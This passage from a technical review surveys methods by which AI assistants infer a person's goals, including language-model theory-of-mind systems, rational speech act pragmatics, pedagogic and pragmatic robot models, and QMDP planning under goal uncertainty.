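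AutoToM, which Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, describe, uses a language model to do this. It starts with the simplest model that could answer a question about somebody's mental state. The language model suggests a few values for each hidden quantity and estimates the probabilities that connect them, and the program combines these by Bayes' rule. If the answer is still uncertain, AutoToM adds another mental state or considers an earlier action. It scores a model $M$ for a question $q$ by

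$$U(M, q) = -H\big(P(q \mid X)\big) - \alpha |M|,$$

where $X$ is what the observer has seen, $H$ is the entropy of the answer, $|M|$ is the number of hidden quantities and α sets the penalty for adding more.

In one of the test stories, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, and then a monkey damages them. The question is whether she believes they are still fresh. The first model uses what she might have seen and leaves the answer uncertain. Kavya then starts arranging the roses in a bouquet. Adding this action settles the question, because it implies that she believes they are fresh.

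Across five sets of such questions, AutoToM scored 80.9%, compared with 63.4% when GPT-4o, the 2024 language model it runs on, answered directly. Models that the researchers specified by hand scored 82.7%, so automating the choice of model reduced accuracy only slightly. But the question about Kavya names both possible beliefs, and an assistant gets no such list. Zhang and colleagues also report that the language model sometimes misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, which would matter for an assistant trying to infer which pasta sauce someone wants.

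Results from a related method suggest that weighing a language model's hypotheses doesn't always help with inferring goals. In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) keep four descriptions of what a person may be thinking. After each action, a language model rates how likely the action is under each description, on a six-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Adding these descriptions to the text improved all four language models' answers about the beliefs of a person searching a house, but worsened their answers about the person's goal: GPT-4o's score fell from 39.8% to 37.8%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 28.6% to 21.4%, Qwen 2.5's from 32.7% to 29.6% and Llama 3.3's from 42.9% to 27.6%. The descriptions in the published example are mostly about where the person expects to find things, which may be why they helped only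 with beliefs.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a system that predicts behaviour without inferring goals. A language model reads a record of someone's behaviour and writes short Python programs that could have produced it. Each program predicts one action at a time. ROTE gives that action a probability of $1 - \varepsilon$, divides the remaining $\varepsilon$ equally among the other actions, and weights the programs by Bayes' rule. With six possible actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a program's weight is multiplied by 0.9 for a correct prediction and by 0.02 for a wrong one, so a single mistake lowers its odds by a factor of 45 relative to a program that predicted correctly.

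In one test, ten people acted out simple routines in a grid world, such as patrolling or moving coloured blocks, and 25 others tried to predict their next actions. ROTE predicted these actions about as accurately as the human observers, and better than AutoToM or a network trained to imitate behaviour. Once ROTE has the programs, it can also run them many steps ahead with little computation, whereas most alternatives need a new call to a language model for each step.

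However, a program can predict what someone will do without showing what they want. If a person always carries cups to the kitchen one at a time, the program will predict the next trip, but an assistant that knew the goal could bring a tray. Human observers were also better than ROTE at predicting behavior in some tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In an assistance game, such a program would be most useful as a low-compute model of people following a routine.

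In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) take a more general view of what these systems are meant to write. They propose that a person's theory of mind, meaning their general understanding of how minds work, is a domain-specific language. This is a programming language designed for one kind of task, as SQL is for querying databases. Their example is memo, a real language with constructions such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". A model of a student looking for a food truck and a model of two people guessing each other's plans would be two programs in it. A single Bayesian network can't represent both situations, because its set of nodes is fixed.

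This proposal is mainly about human cognition, but it suggests a way to build on AutoToM, which can add only a few kinds of mental state to its models. A language like memo would let a system write models of any number of people reasoning about each other to any depth, and memo already runs such models efficiently on graphics processors. The language wouldn't supply the goals, though. Chandra and colleagues deliberately leave knowledge of the outside world out of the theory of mind, even simple facts such as that walls are solid. A system would therefore need another source for the knowledge that oats and fruit can make a parfait.

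### The goal that is not on the list

All of these methods give the true goal no probability if the assistant never proposes it. The assistant may also become confident in a wrong goal, because the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1. Suppose it lists only two goals, both wrong and equally likely beforehand, and the person's actions have a probability of 0.001 under the first and 0.0001 under the second. Bayes' rule then gives the first goal a probability of 91%, even though it explains the actions badly.

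How often this happens depends on the proposals. If each draw has a chance $q$ of producing the true goal, and the algorithm makes $N$ draws after each of $T$ actions, the goal appears at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^{NT}.$$

If each draw has probability $q = 0.01$ of proposing a particular goal, that goal has a 21% chance of appearing at least once over 12 actions with 2 draws per action, and a 99.8% chance with 50. If $q$ is one in a million, 50 draws per action give it only a 0.06% chance. More draws can therefore make up for mediocre proposals, but not for proposals that almost never produce the goal.

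The Block Words results fit this pattern. The researchers tried a cruder way of guessing, which completed a randomly chosen tower and ignored what the person had just done. Without checking, this halved the probability assigned to the true word, from about 0.14 to 0.07. Checking and extra samples recovered much of the loss. With checking, the new algorithm reached 0.115 with two samples and 0.160 with fifty when it used the cruder guesses, compared with 0.153 and 0.176 when it used the better ones.

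They recovered less when the goal was unusual. In one scenario the word was "chump", and the moves made "jump" and "hump" seem likely. Most participants didn't think of "chump" until the last pause, and the new algorithm with two samples largely missed it too. Exact inference gave it a noticeable probability one pause earlier, even though "chump" had a low prior probability as an uncommon word.

Ma and colleagues provide a more direct test, using 30 multiple-choice questions. When their method compared 20 candidate answers that included four rewordings of the correct one, it chose correctly every time. When a language model had to generate ten candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%. But the questions may be much harder without the options, since a language model that answered them directly, without any candidates, scored only 37%. The fall therefore isn't strong evidence that proposing goals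 is harder than weighing them, and it doesn't show how much better proposals would help.

One possible safeguard is to include "something else" as a hypothesis. Suppose there are five possible actions, each with probability 0.2 under "something else". This hypothesis has a prior of 5%, and the only listed goal has a prior of 95%. If the person takes three actions that each had probability 0.05 under the listed goal, the probability of "something else" rises to 77%. The assistant still doesn't know what the person wants, but it has a reason to propose more goals or to ask. This wouldn't have helped much with "chump", however, because "jump" explained the early moves well.

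Uncertainty among the listed goals is a less reliable sign that the true goal is missing. BALI asks a question when the entropy of its belief is high enough to justify the interruption, and AutoToM stops improving its model when the entropy is low enough. If the true goal is missing and one wrong goal fits much better than the rest, the entropy is low, so BALI does not ask and AutoToM stops improving its model.

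Missing the exact goal matters less when the likely alternatives call for the same help. "Chump" and "jump" both need a U, M and P, so an assistant that inferred the wrong word could still pass the right blocks for a while. The mistake becomes serious when the goals call for different help, particularly if the next action is hard to undo.

The person can also name the missing goal. BALI chooses questions that distinguish between the dishes already on its list, so it might ask whether breakfast should be warm or chilled. It passes the answer back to the language model, which can then propose new dishes. But a one-word answer may not lead the model to propose an unusual dish. Asking "What are you making?" could add that dish to the list immediately.

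## What is gained by treating the person as a communicator?

An assistant asks someone what they are making for breakfast, and they reply "something with oats". Porridge and flapjacks both contain oats, but people who want porridge usually just say "porridge". The answer is therefore better evidence for flapjacks than its literal meaning suggests. People choose their words, and often their actions, with an audience in mind. An assistant that allows for this can learn more from each word or action, which leaves it with fewer goals to plan for. But it can be badly misled if the person isn't communicating in the way it expects.

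### Why "blue" probably means the square

The rational speech act (RSA) model describes this kind of reasoning as a chain of two listeners and a speaker. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) illustrates the model with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants to refer to one of them and can say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

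The chain starts with a literal listener, $L_0$, who rules out the objects that the word doesn't fit:

$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,[\![u]\!](s).$$

Here $s$ is an object, $u$ is a word, and $[\![u]\!](s)$ is 1 if the word is true of the object and 0 if not. On hearing "blue", this listener gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 0.5 each.

The speaker, $S_1$, prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right object:

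$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big).$$

$C(u)$ is the effort of saying the word. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with α in place of β and with informing the listener as the reward. If α = 1 and all words take the same effort, the speaker chooses words with these probabilities:

| Object | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
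| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Finally, a pragmatic listener, $L_1$, applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,P_{S_1}(u \mid s).$$

On hearing "blue", this listener gives the blue square a probability of $\tfrac{1}{2} / (\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}) = 0.6$, because someone who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

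The size of this effect depends on α. With α = 4, the probability of the square rises to 0.89, because a more careful speaker would hardly ever say "blue" for the circle. The best guess also depends on the prior. With α = 1, the circle is the better guess if it was initially more than 1.5 times as likely as the square.

One weakness of the model is that the pragmatic listener can never recover a meaning that the literal listener has ruled out. *(RSA)^2* (2025) proves this and extends the model to figurative language by letting the listener consider which rhetorical strategy the speaker is using. Without an extension of this kind, an assistant could only interpret "I could eat a horse" literally.

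The model also takes more computation than literal interpretation. To interpret one word, the listener must work out what the speaker might have said instead, for every object the speaker might have meant. That means computing 12 entries per layer in this example, and 80,000 with 100 possible phrases and 800 goals. RSA therefore doesn't help with long lists of goals unless something else shortens them first.

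### Showing and doing

The same reasoning applies to actions if an inverse planner takes the place of the literal listener. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a study first presented in 2016, model a demonstrator who chooses a path $j$ according to what an observer would conclude from it:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid \theta) \propto P_{\text{observe}}(\theta \mid j)^{\alpha}.$$

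The observer in this formula assumes that the demonstrator is simply pursuing the goal.

Suppose somebody who wants tea is equally likely to reach first for the kettle or the tea tin. Somebody who wants soup reaches for the kettle 40% of the time, for the tea tin 5% of the time, and for the cupboard otherwise. With equal priors, an observer who sees the person reach for the kettle is 56% sure they want tea, while an observer who sees them reach for the tin is 91% sure. A tea drinker who wants to be understood should therefore start with the tin. The formula gives that choice a probability of 62% if α = 1 and 92% if α = 5, even though the two actions are equally good for making tea.

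Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave like this. In their first experiment, 60 people moved through a small grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and the others earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, one route revealed the goal sooner than the other. Those whose bonus depended on a partner took that route 1.82 times per goal on average, compared with 1.05 for the others.

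In the second experiment, each of three tile colours could be safe or lose the player points, which made eight possible reward functions. People who were showing the task walked over several safe colours and often doubled back, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm also recovered the true rewards better from their paths than from the others' paths, even though it did not model teaching. An assistant can therefore benefit from a helpful demonstrator without modelling the person's intention to teach.

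The model did not match people's behavior perfectly. For the third goal in the first experiment, the model predicted no difference between the groups, but people who were showing swerved more often on their way to it. Ho and colleagues suggest that they did this to make their final approach look more direct.

The formula also takes a lot of computation, because it compares each path with every alternative. With four possible moves at each step, there are 262,144 nine-step paths. Ho and colleagues kept the number manageable by limiting path length and dropping very unlikely paths.

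### Signals nobody asked for

People in those experiments knew that somebody would learn from watching them. Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *Help me help you*, studied whether people also signal when they are just trying to get a job done. Eighty pairs played ten games each on a board with three rooms and ten coloured blocks. One player, the principal, had one of 48 possible secret goals, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C. On each turn, the helper could move a block or pass. The players could communicate only through their moves.

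Many first moves bring the principal one step closer to the goal, but some reveal more about which goal it is. In one example with 48 possible goals, moving a blue block straight to room C would advance the principal's goal and five others, while moving a green block off a blue one would advance the principal's goal and eleven others. A helper that ruled out every goal the move didn't advance would be left with 6 goals in the first case and 12 in the second.

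Principals' useful first moves tended to rule out more goals than useful moves picked at random. A model of a principal who considers what the helper will infer also ranked people's first moves higher than did a model of a principal who considers only progress towards the goal. This is good evidence that people signal without being told to, although the results don't show how much time the signalling saved.

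The evidence about helpers is weaker. They passed on more than 40% of their first turns and acted more as the game went on. A model that passes when the two most likely goals are close in probability reproduced this better than one that always weighs up the best move. But both of Kumar and Steyvers's helper models apply ordinary inverse planning, so they did not test a helper who treats the principal's moves as deliberate signals. Helpers may also have passed because they were unsure which goals were possible.

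People do seem to interpret each other this way in conversation. In *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games* (Khani, Goodman and Liang, 2018), 168 pairs played 1,680 games in which they looked for an object such as "B2". One player could see only the objects' letters and the other only their digits, and they took turns either sending one or two words or clicking on an object. In one game, the first player says "square" and the second answers "circle" instead of clicking on the square. The first player can conclude that the square's digit is not 2, since otherwise the second player would have clicked on it.

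Khani and colleagues modelled a player who looks ahead, learns from earlier messages and reasons about the partner's strategy. The model predicted people's choices better than versions without lookahead or without reasoning about strategy. Using the whole conversation improved its predictions only in longer games. The game had only six objects, so there were 64 possibilities for what each player privately knew, few enough for the model to include them all.

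### Planning with a person who signals

A demonstrator who only wants to be understood may waste time on signals, whereas a person cooking with an assistant mainly wants dinner. Fisac and colleagues therefore make informing the robot valuable only to the extent that a better-informed robot is more helpful. The person follows the Boltzmann rule, but the value of each action now depends on the robot's belief $b$:

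$$\pi_H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big).$$

The robot uses this formula to interpret what the person does. This makes the calculation circular, because $Q$ depends on how the robot will respond, the response depends on how it interprets the action, and the interpretation depends on $Q$. The planner has to work backwards from the end of the task to find an interpretation and a way of acting that are consistent with each other. Researchers call such a person pedagogic and such a robot pragmatic.

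In the test kitchen, a person wants soup, but the robot starts by expecting salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but salad also needs spinach, and soup needs the tomatoes puréed, which only the robot can do. On the second turn, the person waits. The pragmatic robot reasons that somebody who wanted salad would have added spinach to confirm that, so it switches to soup. A literal robot sees the same pause and still gets the recipe wrong, because it assumes the person acts as if the robot already knew what they wanted.

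Fisac and colleagues also computed how often the pair would make the right dish with four possible recipes:

| Simulated person | Literal robot, person ignores its beliefs | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always picks the best action | 71% | 100% |

The improvement is large except when the person acts almost at random. But the two columns differ in both the person and the robot, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the robot's interpretation. The people are also simulated and behave exactly as the robot expects.

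This approach makes it possible to plan for a realistic person who signals. Malik and colleagues then did this in larger kitchens, where the person chose actions that were worse in themselves but revealed the recipe sooner. The approach does not make assistance games tractable, as Fisac and colleagues point out, because the resulting problem resembles a POMDP and POMDPs are PSPACE-complete. One difficulty is that the number of beliefs to plan for grows quickly with the number of recipes. If a planner rounds every probability to the nearest tenth, four recipes allow 286 possible beliefs and twenty allow about 20 million.

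A second difficulty is that more than one code can work. In Fisac and colleagues' example, a person could press a blue button to ask for the blue object, but if both players expect the button to mean the red one, neither has any reason to change. People usually settle on the obvious pairing, but both are equally valid in the model.

The person and the assistant can also learn a code by trial and error. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the total shortfall against their 63% benchmark grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. It grows only as $\sqrt{T}$ if the two agree beforehand on how the person can announce a new code through a sequence of actions. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round after a million rounds is about 3% without that agreement and 0.1% with it. But the assistant in this game sees the reward after every round, which the usual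 assistance game does not allow.

### A limit on what a literal assistant can learn

Lazarski and Fisac avoid most of this planning by looking for games in which a single action can reveal the goal. They first prove that if a robot assumes the person acts alone, it often can't learn enough from one action, however rational the person is.

In their example, a person and a robot take turns building a shape from four blocks. Two are already in place, one on top of the other. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a prior probability of 0.2, and the person puts a block at the side.

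A perfectly rational person acting alone would always do this for the wide shape. For the tall shape, both placements are equally good, so they would do it half the time. The robot's belief in the wide shape therefore becomes

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Raising β any further can't change this, because the person is already choosing the best action every time. Lazarski and Fisac call this the inference ceiling. In general, suppose an action is one of $k$ equally good choices for the true goal $\theta$ and one of $m$ for the only other goal. As β grows, the belief approaches

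$$\frac{m\,b(\theta)}{m\,b(\theta) + k\,(1 - b(\theta))},$$

which is below 1 unless the robot was certain already. If both goals have exactly the same best actions, the belief doesn't move at all.

In the block task, if the prior probability that the person wants the wide shape is below 1/3, the robot's belief in it stays below one half, so the robot always completes the tall shape. It puts the last block on top if the person puts one at the side, and at the side if the person puts one on top. A person who wants the wide shape therefore cannot get it. In *One Step to Alignment*, the Princeton thesis on the same result, Lazarski (2026) presents this as a basic limitation of methods that treat the robot as a passive observer.

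The ceiling applies to each action separately, so it matters less in a longer task. In this example, each such placement doubles the odds of the wide shape. If the person could repeat it, the belief would rise from 1/5 to 1/3, then 1/2, then 2/3. The proof is therefore most worrying when the robot has to commit early.

### Four levels of reasoning

To get past the ceiling, the pragmatic robot reasons about a person who is reasoning about a simpler robot. Lazarski and Fisac number the players from 0 to 3:

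- H0 is a person who pursues the goal as if alone.
- R1 is a robot that assumes the person is H0. It usually picks the action it thinks best, but sometimes picks another.
- H2 is a person who expects to work with R1 and chooses actions that will lead R1 to help.
- R3 is a robot that assumes the person is H2. This is the robot that actually acts.

Suppose each correctly placed block is worth 1 and each wrongly placed one costs 1. With a prior of 0.2 and a rationality parameter of 1 for R1, H2 can predict R1's responses. If H2 puts a block at the side, R1 is one-third sure of the wide shape and puts the last block at the side 34% of the time. If H2 puts a block on top, R1 is sure of the tall shape but still puts the last block on top 12% of the time by mistake. The person's two options then have these expected values:

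| Goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the wide shape should put the block at the side, and someone who wants the tall one should put it on top. H0 was indifferent between the two placements when building the tall shape, but H2 is not, because a block at the side might lead R1 to think the person wants the wide shape. If H2 always takes the best action, R3 can infer with certainty from a block at the side that the person wants the wide shape, whatever the prior was.

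A less reliable person gives a weaker signal. With β = 5, H2 would put the block at the side 99% of the time for the wide shape and 10% of the time for the tall one. Seeing the block at the side would raise R3's belief in the wide shape from 20% to 71%, which is enough for it to respond correctly.

This result depends on R1 making mistakes. If R1 always took the action it thought best, it would complete the tall shape regardless, so someone who wanted the wide shape would have no reason to prefer either placement. As R1 becomes more reliable, the difference between the placements shrinks exponentially. When R1's rationality parameter is 10, the difference is about 0.0025, and the person would need a β of more than a thousand to signal reliably. The designer can choose a more error-prone R1, but real people are unlikely to work out its error rate. They would more plausibly find the code natural,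 and Lazarski and Fisac compare it to an obvious meeting point that strangers choose without discussing it.

### When one action is enough

Lazarski and Fisac call a game action-separable if it meets two conditions. Each goal must have its own best actions for H2, with none shared between goals. Signalling the goal through any of these actions must also leave the pair able to do as well as if the robot had known the goal all along.

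They prove that, in such a game, a fully rational H2 and R3 are an optimal pair for the whole game, however many steps remain. The person's first action reveals the goal, and from then on the robot acts as if it had always known it. Revealing the goal this way loses no reward, so the pair gets as much as a fully informed pair would, which is the most any pair can get.

The block task meets both conditions. If the person places a block at the side for the wide shape or on top for the tall one, the robot can still finish the right shape and earn the full 2 points. The office-supplies example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fails the second condition, because the person gave up 0.02 to send the signal.

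The algorithm checks the conditions and finds the code at the same time:

1. For each action the person could take, it computes what R1 would believe and how R1 would respond.
2. For each goal, it finds the actions that would be best for H2.
3. If two goals share one of these actions, or if one of them has a cost, it reports that the game is not action-separable.
4. Otherwise, it returns the list of which actions stand for which goal.

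The algorithm's running time is proportional to $|\Theta| \times |A^H| \times |A^R|$, the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. With five of each, that is 125 combinations. The algorithm doesn't search over beliefs or future conversations, so it is much faster than solving a POMDP. However, it needs the value of each pair of actions when both players know the goal, which requires first solving an ordinary planning problem for every goal.

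The first condition also severely limits the number of goals. Each goal needs at least one action of its own, so a person with five actions can signal at most five goals in one step. The running time grows only linearly with the number of goals, but the method stops applying long before that becomes useful. Merging equivalent actions, as Lazarski and Fisac do, leaves even fewer signals. In the block task only two remain, and the first block carries no information because both shapes start the same way.

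Cleverer interpretation cannot remove this limit. Suppose the person has one of 20 equally likely goals and can signal it with one of five actions. The robot responds once and succeeds only if its response matches the goal. It can give at most five different responses, one for each action, so it succeeds at most a quarter of the time. More steps would help, since two actions in a row can distinguish 25 goals. But to identify one of $10^{400}$ buildings, a person with five actions per step would need at least 573 steps, even with a perfect code. Lazarski and Fisac leave the case where one action fits several goals to future work.

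That case may be easier than it sounds, because the robot doesn't always need to know the exact goal. If two goals call for the same help now, using the same signal for both does no harm yet. The algorithm would still reject such a game, so its conditions are stricter than a useful assistant needs.

The only test so far is the block task with its two shapes. Lazarski and Fisac computed the beliefs of the literal and pragmatic robots for a range of priors and values of β, and the results match the theory. No people took part, so the test doesn't show whether anyone would use the code.

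### What if the person is not communicating?

A pragmatic robot can do worse than a literal one if it treats ordinary actions as signals. The block task shows how. Suppose the prior of 0.2 is accurate, so one person in five wants the wide shape. Someone who wants the tall shape and gives no thought to the robot puts a block at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot takes this as a request for the wide shape and spoils the building. The pairs would complete the right shape this often:

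| | Person communicates | Person acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right for four out of five people. The pragmatic robot does better on average only if more than half of the people communicate as it expects.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that a similar ranking holds in every game where the two players share a reward. From best to worst, with ties allowed, the pairs are:

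1. a pragmatic robot with a pedagogic person;
2. a literal robot with a pedagogic person;
3. a literal robot with a literal person;
4. a pragmatic robot with a literal person.

A pedagogic person does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. A literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because the pedagogic person chooses actions that suit it at least as well as a literal person's would. A literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. A robot that wrongly assumes the person is communicating therefore never does better than one that wrongly assumes the person is not.

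The ranking still favours the pragmatic robot when people really are teaching, but Milli and Dragan did not find that advantage in the coloured-tile data from Ho and colleagues, where a robot had to work out which of the eight reward functions each person had. With people who were teaching, the literal robot was slightly more accurate, although that difference could be due to chance. As expected, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The pragmatic robot was better on paths simulated from the model of a teacher, so the problem must be that real teachers differ from the model.

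One reason is that some people told to teach don't behave much like teachers. The literal model fit 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those told to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the result, because the pragmatic robot was still more accurate in the simulation. Real people must also have departed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan did not identify.

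A model that treats each action as a mixture of teaching and ordinary behaviour predicted people's paths much better than a model of either alone, but it didn't improve the robot's guesses about the rewards. Milli and Dragan point out that predicting actions and inferring goals are different tasks, and they give a small example in which the model that predicts better infers worse. But their example assumes that two goals are equally likely, when one is twice as common in the data. With the right prior, the better predictor also infers better. The general point still holds for imperfect models. An error in an action's predicted probability cancels out in Bayes' rule if it is proportionally the same for every goal, but a much smaller error that favours one goal does not.

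These results are a serious objection to building pragmatic robots on the assumption that people will act pedagogically. However, they come from one data set and a task in which the robot only watches. The teachers never saw what the robot had concluded, so they couldn't correct it. In an assistance game, the person sees the robot act and can respond, which might make people more pedagogic or at least limit the damage when the robot misreads them.

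Lazarski and Fisac reply that people's control over the outcome matters as well as accuracy. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control because it responds more to what they do, even when its model of them is wrong. The block task supports this up to a point. With a prior of 0.2, a person can get either shape from the pragmatic robot but only the tall one from the literal robot. Someone who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can try the other placement next time, but nothing they do would help with the literal robot.

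But this control helps only people who know the code. In the same task, someone who wants the tall shape and doesn't know it gets the wrong building half the time from the pragmatic robot and never from the literal one. The reply therefore shows what people could achieve with a pragmatic robot, while Milli and Dragan's data describe what people actually do. Having people use both robots repeatedly could show whether they learn the code and how many mistakes they make first.

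## How should an assistant act when it is still unsure of the goal?

An assistant usually has to act before it is certain of the person's goal, however well it interprets their actions. Suppose two assistants both think a person is 60% likely to want tea and 40% likely to want soup. One fetches a tea bag at once, and the other stands still until it is 90% sure. Both may have applied Bayes' rule perfectly, but which is more useful depends on how bad a mistake would be and how soon the person will make the goal clear.

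Many robots have followed the second policy, which roboticists call predict-then-act. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, tested it on a robot arm that people steered with a joystick to pick up one of several bites of food on a plate. The arm had to infer which bite the person wanted. On average, it took 29.4 seconds to predict the bite with enough confidence to start helping, and it helped only 31% of the time. Much of this delay was unnecessary, because turning the fork the right way and bringing it close to the plate would have helped with every bite.

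### Averaging over the goals

An assistant can start earlier if it scores each possible action against every goal and weights the scores by its belief:

$$a^R = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, Q(s, a; \theta).$$

Here $b(\theta)$ is the probability of goal θ, and $Q(s, a; \theta)$ is the expected total reward if the assistant takes action $a$ now and knows from the next step on that the goal is θ. This rule is a shortcut called QMDP, which picks the action with the best expected value by assuming that all uncertainty vanishes after the next step. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits it to Michael Littman and colleagues, who published it in 1995.

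QMDP needs much less computation than exact planning. With twenty goals, the assistant solves twenty ordinary MDPs and takes a weighted average, without planning over beliefs. None of the exact methods Hauskrecht tried could solve a maze with only 20 rooms, six actions and eight possible observations.

The disadvantage of QMDP is that it is too optimistic. Hauskrecht proves that its estimate of the achievable reward is never below the true optimum, since a planner that is about to learn the goal can do at least as well as one that may not. This optimism can make the assistant choose the wrong action only if it raises the value of some actions more than others.

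### An assistant that waits for ever

Suppose there are two equally likely goals. The right help is worth 5 and the wrong help costs 5. The assistant can also ask which goal is right, which costs 1, or wait, which is free. The person says and does nothing unless the assistant asks. For simplicity, ignore discounting. The choices then compare as follows:

| Choice | Value according to QMDP | What the pair really earns |
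|---|---|---|
| Help with either goal now | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then help | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 5 | 0, if the assistant keeps waiting |

QMDP gives waiting a value of 5 because it assumes the assistant will know the goal at the next step and can then give the right help. But the person stays silent, so the belief is still 50/50. The calculation then gives the same result at every step, and the assistant waits forever.

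Changing the numbers won't make QMDP ask a question that only provides information, as long as waiting has no penalty. If asking has a penalty of $c$, QMDP values it at exactly $c$ less than waiting, whatever the belief, because it assumes the assistant will get the information either way.

An assistant using QMDP may ask a question if the penalty for waiting is large. If each step of waiting carries a penalty of 2, for instance, waiting is worth 3 and asking is worth 4, so the assistant asks. Hauskrecht notes that QMDP can choose actions of this kind even when a fully informed planner never would. But in this example QMDP gives the same value to asking what colour the person would paint their house, because it assumes the assistant will know the goal at the next step whatever it asks.

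### People who keep acting

In an assistance game, the person usually doesn't stay silent. Someone who wants tea walks to the kettle whether or not the assistant asks, so waiting really does provide information. Suppose that rewards in the example are discounted by γ = 0.95, and that at each step the person has probability $p$ of giving the goal away. Asking is now worth $-1 + 0.95 \times 5 = 3.75$, and waiting until the goal is clear is worth

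$$\frac{5 \gamma p}{1 - \gamma(1 - p)}.$$

This is more than 3.75 if $p$ is above about 16%. QMDP would therefore often be right to wait when the person is busy with the task, even though it greatly overestimates how quickly it will learn the goal. Fern and colleagues' entropy bound for short-sighted help relies on similar free information, since each rejected suggestion rules out some goals.

Javdani and colleagues chose QMDP because the person moves the joystick throughout, and each movement updates the robot's belief about the goal without the robot having to gather information. They also argue that a robot that tried to gather information could be annoying. It might push the arm to a place where the person's next movement would best distinguish between the goals, even if the person did not want the arm there.

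The robot updated its help 50 times a second. In the grasping and feeding tasks, people reached their goals faster and used the joystick less than with predict-then-act, where the robot waits until it is confident about one goal before helping. They preferred the new method for feeding but had no clear preference for grasping. In a third task, where a person wrapped boxes while a robot stamped others, people spent less time idle and less time in collision with the robot. The results for total time were mixed, because a predict-then-act robot can use a better motion planner once it has settled on a goal.

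The study used real people and real robots, so it is good evidence that QMDP works when the person keeps giving input. It is less informative about assistants that work on their own for long stretches. If somebody types a request to a coding assistant and goes to lunch, they won't be there to correct a misunderstanding for the next hour. The assistant then has to consider how its own actions could change what it knows, which requires belief-space planning. The same applies if the person's behaviour would reveal the goal only after the assistant has done something it can't undo.

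QMDP can also be exact. Lazarski and Fisac use a two-player version of it in their action-separable games, where the person's first action reveals the goal and the uncertainty vanishes, as QMDP assumes. They acknowledge that the approximation is rarely this accurate for typical POMDPs.

### A person who plans for both players

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) combines QMDP with a detailed model of how people act and speak. Its assistant, CLIPS, plays a two-player version of Doors, Keys & Gems. The person wants one of four gems, and the assistant can fetch keys and unlock doors. The person might take a few steps and then say "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys on the board.

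A pedagogic person would choose words and actions by predicting how they would change the assistant's belief. CLIPS uses a simpler human model based on research into joint intentionality, the human ability to think of a group as a single agent with a shared goal. The person works out a plan for both players, as if they controlled the assistant too, and expects it to do its part. For a goal $g$, the plan gives each pair of actions the probability

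$$\pi(a^H, a^R \mid s, g) \propto \exp\big(-\beta\, \hat{Q}(s, a^H, a^R; g)\big),$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the estimated cost of reaching the goal after those two actions. This is Boltzmann rationality for a team, with a minus sign because lower costs are better. Neither player has to reason about what the other believes, which avoids the circular calculation in Fisac and colleagues' model.

The person may also say part of the plan aloud. The model describes this in three steps:

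1. At each moment, the person speaks with a fixed probability.
2. If they speak, they look ahead in the joint plan for notable actions, such as unlocking a door or handing over a key, and pick a few of them at random.
3. They put those actions into words. A large language model, given some examples, estimates how likely each sentence would be.

To score a sentence $u$ against a plan, CLIPS adds up the ways in which the plan could have led to it:

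$$P(u \mid \pi) = \sum_{c} P(u \mid c)\, P(c \mid \pi),$$

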